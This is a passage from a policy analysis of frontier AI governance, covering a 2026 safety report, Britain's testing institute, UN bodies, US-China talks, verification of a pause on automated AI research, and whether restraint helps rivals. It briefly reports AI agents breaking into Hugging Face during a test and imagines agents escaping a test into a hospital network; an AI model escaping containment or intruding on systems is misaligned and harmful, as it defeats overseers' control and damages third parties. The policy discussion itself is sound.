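The fullest recent statement is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference. Zeng Yi, who runs a safety institute in Beijing, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who works at Cambridge, led the report, with contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Western safety groups. It defines frontier AI by capability, with no compute threshold. It places loss of control, deception and self-replication in its gravest category, "catastrophic and existential risks", but describes crime, false information and failures in critical systems as more pressing today because they have already caused harm. It recommends assessing catastrophic risks ahead of time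 because researchers don't yet understand well what would trigger them.

For harms that would be hard to reverse, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh recommend setting capability thresholds in advance, testing for dangerous abilities before deployment, and ensuring that people can take over a system, roll it back or shut it down. Much of this is similar to what OpenAI or Google DeepMind might recommend. But the report does not represent any government's position, and checks before deployment come late for a model already doing research inside a company.

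It also assesses how prepared 24 countries are, and finds that fewer than 30% have fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. China's experts and California's legislators have both identified this weakness.

### Britain's testing institute

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. It has no power to demand access to a model or stop its release. In January 2026, Britain still had no statute on frontier AI for the institute to enforce.

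The institute has still been useful. IFP notes that it has reported cybersecurity incidents similar to the Hugging Face break-in, though less complex. Britain has the opposite problem to the EU, whose AI Office has strong powers but few testers. Britain could fix its problem with a short statute giving the institute a right of access, whereas the EU would need years to assemble skilled staff. Until Britain does so, the institute relies on companies to grant access voluntarily, and they are most likely to refuse when a test would delay a valuable model.

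### International reports and the United Nations

The main international bodies gather evidence and leave the rules to governments. The *International AI Safety Report*, which grew out of the Bletchley summit and is chaired by Yoshua Bengio, summarises research without recommending particular policies. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite it, along with METR's time horizons, so Chinese and Western experts are at least arguing from some of the same measurements.

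In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel's reports are meant to inform policy without prescribing it. Neither body can inspect a data centre or forbid a training run, and both exclude military AI. They give countries without a frontier developer a voice, but an agreement to slow automated research would depend mostly on two governments.

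### Talks between the United States and China

US and Chinese negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the talks as candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping then agreed in Washington to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reported that they planned to develop the idea at a summit in Shenzhen on November 18 and 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release.

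If an American company's agents escaped a test and entered a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing would have no quick way to tell an accident from an attack. A prompt call through the channel might prevent retaliation. But just before the summit, public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). Washington would also first have to learn of the accident from the company, and the Hugging Face incident became public only because the companies chose to disclose it.

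Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an arms-control treaty for AI is very unlikely in the foreseeable future. American legislators disagree about even modest cooperation. The June draft would have barred China from US-led coalitions on AI standards unless the US trade representative certified that China complied with world trade rules. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo plans a bill to let American laboratories and universities work with Chinese counterparts on safety tests and verification.

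### What an agreement on automated research would have to verify

Suppose both governments agreed that no company would use a much stronger new model for AI research until it had waited 90 days. Each would want proof that the other was complying:

| What inspectors must establish | What they could use now | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales and customs records; location checks that Nvidia now requires of some overseas cloud companies | A reliable count of smuggled chips and of computing that companies rent abroad |
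| What a data centre is doing | Company logs, visits | A way to check the work without revealing secrets |
| How large a training run was | Number of chips, their speed and running time | Proof that nobody ran another part elsewhere |
| Whether a new model is doing research | Staff interviews and internal records, as in METR's work at Anthropic | Access that a rival government would accept |

Inspectors have to account for nearly every chip. If a country had a million chips of the kind in the earlier examples and inspectors could account for 99% of them, the missing 10,000 could finish a run of 10^26 operations in nine or ten months. To account for the rest, a government might have to go as far as the draft treaty on superintelligence, which sets a limit of 16 unmonitored chips.

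Research is even harder to verify than large training runs. A large training run occupies thousands of chips for months, but a model that designs experiments for its successor is answering requests, much as it would for a customer. An inspector would have to read the requests to tell the difference, and they are among a company's most valuable secrets. METR needed 11 weeks of Anthropic's cooperation even to roughly estimate the company's pace, and a Chinese inspector would get much less help.

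Besides a verifiable data centre, IFP wants an American consortium to build test hardware, and intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring computing without the other side's help. It would use the dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. These are still recommendations, which suggests the technology has far to go. For now, the two governments could plausibly verify that big data centres exist and exchange incident reports, but they could not verify a 90-day wait.

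### Whether restraint only helps rivals

Anyone who proposes slowing down one country's developers meets the objection that the others will simply overtake them. How true this is depends on the size of the lead and on how followers keep up. Take the middle of ChinaTalk's estimates of the American lead, 6.5 months at present and 13.5 if Chinese developers could not copy or learn from American models. Suppose American companies then stopped improving their models for six months and kept the newest ones private:

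- lead left if Chinese developers kept their present pace: 6.5 − 6 = 0.5 months
- lead left if they lost the whole benefit of copying: 13.5 − 6 = 7.5 months

The true figure would be somewhere in between, because Chinese developers have already learned from the models on sale. A country that paused alone for a long time could therefore lose most of its lead, and the objection is serious against a pause of a year or more. It is much weaker against a 90-day wait, which in the earlier example would make American companies lose about 73 days of progress a year.

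Restraint benefits others besides rivals. An American company's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and better containment would have protected Hugging Face regardless of what Chinese developers were doing. A company that delays training to secure its model weights also makes them harder for a rival to steal.

Governments can also affect the gap in other ways, and Washington has not always tried to widen it. In December 2025 the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped and Nvidia later halted the H200 sales. At the speed assumed in the earlier examples, that many chips could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three days. An administration willing to approve sales on this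 scale has weak grounds to argue that a few weeks of safety testing would give away the lead.

In November, members of both parties pushed to add tighter chip controls to the annual defence bill. IFP favours such controls because a longer lead would give the United States more leverage in negotiations and more time to manage automated research. Tighter controls might also make Beijing less willing to admit inspectors, and that risk is worth taking only if the United States uses the extra time for safety.

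### What would settle it

New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and the Illinois audits begin in 2028. The case for a single national rule will be stronger if developers can show that complying with three state laws costs much more than complying with one, and weaker if they mostly file the same documents three times. A federal law that matched the strictest state rules, with enough staff to enforce it, would remove most of the reason for separate state laws on frontier AI.

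The next serious incident that crosses the border with China will be more informative than another joint statement, particularly if the responsible government reports it before the other finds out. It would also be very significant if Chinese regulators held back a domestic model over the risk of losing control of it, since their binding rules have so far focused on other dangers.

Ways of checking compliance with an AI treaty can be tested before any treaty exists. One team could hide an unauthorised training run, or a model doing forbidden research, among ordinary work in a data centre, and a second team could try to find it without seeing the company's secrets. If the second team usually succeeded, governments would have an inspection method they could offer each other.

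Assessing the argument about rivals requires better measurements of the gap between the two countries' best models, using the same tests on both and including internal models where possible. These measurements would be most useful before and after a delay long enough to have a measurable effect, and Anthropic's six-week postponement of pretraining is probably too short for that.
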